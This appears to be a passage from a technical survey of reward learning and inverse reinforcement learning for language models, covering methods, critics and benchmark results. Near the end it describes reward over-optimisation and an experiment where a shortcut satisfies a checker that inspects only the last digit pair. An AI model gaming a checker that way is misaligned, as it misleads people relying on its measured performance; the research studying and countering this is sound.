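These results do not show that the model surpassed its demonstrations, which came from a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's language models. It was compared with the starting model and the preference-trained one. Chen and colleagues had noticed a persistent gap in quality between the demonstrations and the fine-tuned model's responses, so the model could improve a good deal just by matching the demonstrations. They acknowledge that a fixed human target "imposes a ceiling" on performance.

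### Learning a reward from written responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, learn a reward r(x, y) for whole responses. They choose the reward that makes the written responses most likely under the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · (KL divergence from a reference model).

The reference model is usually the model before training. The best policy gives a response a probability proportional to p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so fitting the reward to demonstrations is maximum-entropy IRL with the reference model in place of a uniformly random chooser. If the reward is unrestricted, this fitting is visitation matching, and the learned reward is β log(p_data / p_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. This reward measures how much more often the writers give a response than the reference model does.

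Li and colleagues illustrate their method's advantage over fine-tuning with an example that has three possible responses, a uniform reference model and a single demonstration. Fine-tuning gives the demonstrated response all the probability. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, their method gives that response only exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β)), or 79% when R is 2β. The other two responses split the remainder equally, and they receive it only because the reward is limited. This protects against overfitting to one example, but it adds no information about which of those two responses is better.

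Another 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence that reward learning helps with responses outside the demonstrations. They trained only on the preferred responses from a dataset of preferred and rejected ones. On new prompts, plain fine-tuning made the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, while the reward-learning methods did the reverse. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the best version of their method raised the average benchmark score from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, a special case of one of their algorithms, reached 61.02. The baselines were again other ways of training the model. Li and colleagues also say it isn't clear what their policy converges to.

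Wulfmeier and colleagues start directly from a divergence between the model's and the writers' visitation counts. After some algebra, the loss for each written token a, which turns text s into s′, becomes

−log π(a | s) + λ [v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′)]²,

where v is a learned value for each text. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. By the soft planning equations, the expression in brackets is the reward that the policy and values imply, up to scale. The penalty therefore keeps the implied rewards small and connects the choice of each token to what follows it.

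Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this in 2024 on summarising, translation and school mathematics. It gave small gains in task performance over fine-tuning and, on some tasks, much more varied responses. Across the model's responses, the learned reward's rank correlation with the standard score was 0.64 for one summarising task and 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. The summary and translation scores measure overlap with a reference text, so a reward for resembling the demonstrations should match them more easily than it matches correctness. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low mathematics figure to the accuracy score, which depends only on the final number.

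Swamy and colleagues raised a theoretical doubt about these methods in 2025. They proved that if ℓ in SPIN is replaced with a linear function, the average update is exactly the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The contribution from the model's own responses is

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = 0,

because probabilities always sum to one. More generally, a reward model can't contain more information about what people want than the data used to train it.

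Learning a reward first often works better in practice. Swamy and colleagues suggest this is because, for many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. A simple reward then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Their summarisation experiments, which used preference data, fit this explanation. For example, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Simplicity plays the same role here as the single shared feature did at the junction, and carries the same risk of extending the writers' bad habits.

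### Adversarial training of reasoning

Recent language models often reason at length before answering, while demonstrations may contain only the answer. Fine-tuning such a model directly on these answers would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to the written answer, which isn't feasible. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a learned reward instead. A critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The model earns a reward when the critic chooses wrongly, and a smaller one when the critic declares a tie.

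The method starts from the same likelihood objective as Li and colleagues' method, so it is meant to match the expert's visitation counts for answers but does not constrain the reasoning. The critic is given the expert's answer and the model's together, because a critic given one at a time can do no better than chance once the model matches the expert, just as GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5. The table compares the method with fine-tuning and with training on a checker that has the right answer.

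| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Cai and colleagues' method | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion | 40.7% correct | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 1.5 billion | 35.7% correct | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath problems, 7 billion | 42.3% correct | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% beat the expert's | 25.0% | – |

On the puzzles, the model learned to propose combinations, check them and backtrack, although the demonstrations contained no such reasoning. But the expert answers in mathematics are correct, so a perfect imitator would score 100%. Poetry is the only task here on which a model could surpass the experts, and the judge, GPT-5, chose the model's poem only a quarter of the time.

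*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge to estimate the probability that an answer comes from the reference set, and uses that probability as the only reward. On three tasks with exact answers, this method did as well as training with a checker when the judge was capable enough and training lasted long enough. On a coding version of Countdown, a 32-billion-parameter judge led to better results than the checker, though the model trained with the judge also trained for longer.

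They also trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from the title alone. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading general-purpose models. This test measures how closely a model matches the writers, so it can't show whether the model has surpassed them. An abstract noticeably better than the real ones would score worse because it would be easier to tell apart.

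Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) depart from visitation matching in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They train a critic on experts' written reasoning, but they also label the model's own reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer. The bad examples include expert reasoning with errors inserted. The expert's answer works much like an answer key, so the critic has information about correctness as well as style.

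With the best variant chosen for each case, this method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 85.8%. Using the learned rewards to pick the best of 16 responses from a fine-tuned model raised accuracy in all 18 combinations tested, including those where the reward came from a different dataset. During training, however, the learned reward sometimes rose without any lasting improvement in accuracy.

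### Preferences and checkable answers

A model can learn from preferences and checkable answers that a response is better than what the writers usually produce. A judgement that B is better than A works like the driver's ranking of y above x. A checker that accepts only C goes further, because it identifies C as correct even though no writer gave that answer. The model still has to produce C occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it more common. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing C, there is a 63% chance that C will appear at least once in 1,000 attempts.

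Both kinds of reward can fail on responses unlike those they were designed for. Bou and colleagues note that fixed reward models for language are vulnerable to over-optimisation, the failure that Bakshi and Bose measured in simulated robots. The direction of improvement can also be misleading. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) scored responses on eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and compared a reward for matching the demonstrations' features with one for maximising helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, and another language model judged each trained model against the original 3-billion-parameter model.

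| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then matching the demonstrations' features | 85.8% |

More of a good feature was not always better, and the demonstrations helped show how much was enough. These win rates don't measure any of the models against GPT-5.1 itself. Wiliński and colleagues also caution that limiting the reward to a few named features does not prevent over-optimisation.

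In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace every digit in a sequence according to a fixed rule, but the checker checks only the last pair. A shortcut that gets only that pair right receives the same reward as a correct response.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a checkable reward with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations. As Bou and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the reward by the discriminator's score, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. A response that passes the check by a trick no person would use gets little, which makes the checker harder to exploit. For the same reason, a correct solution gets less reward if it is unlike anything the demonstrators would have produced.
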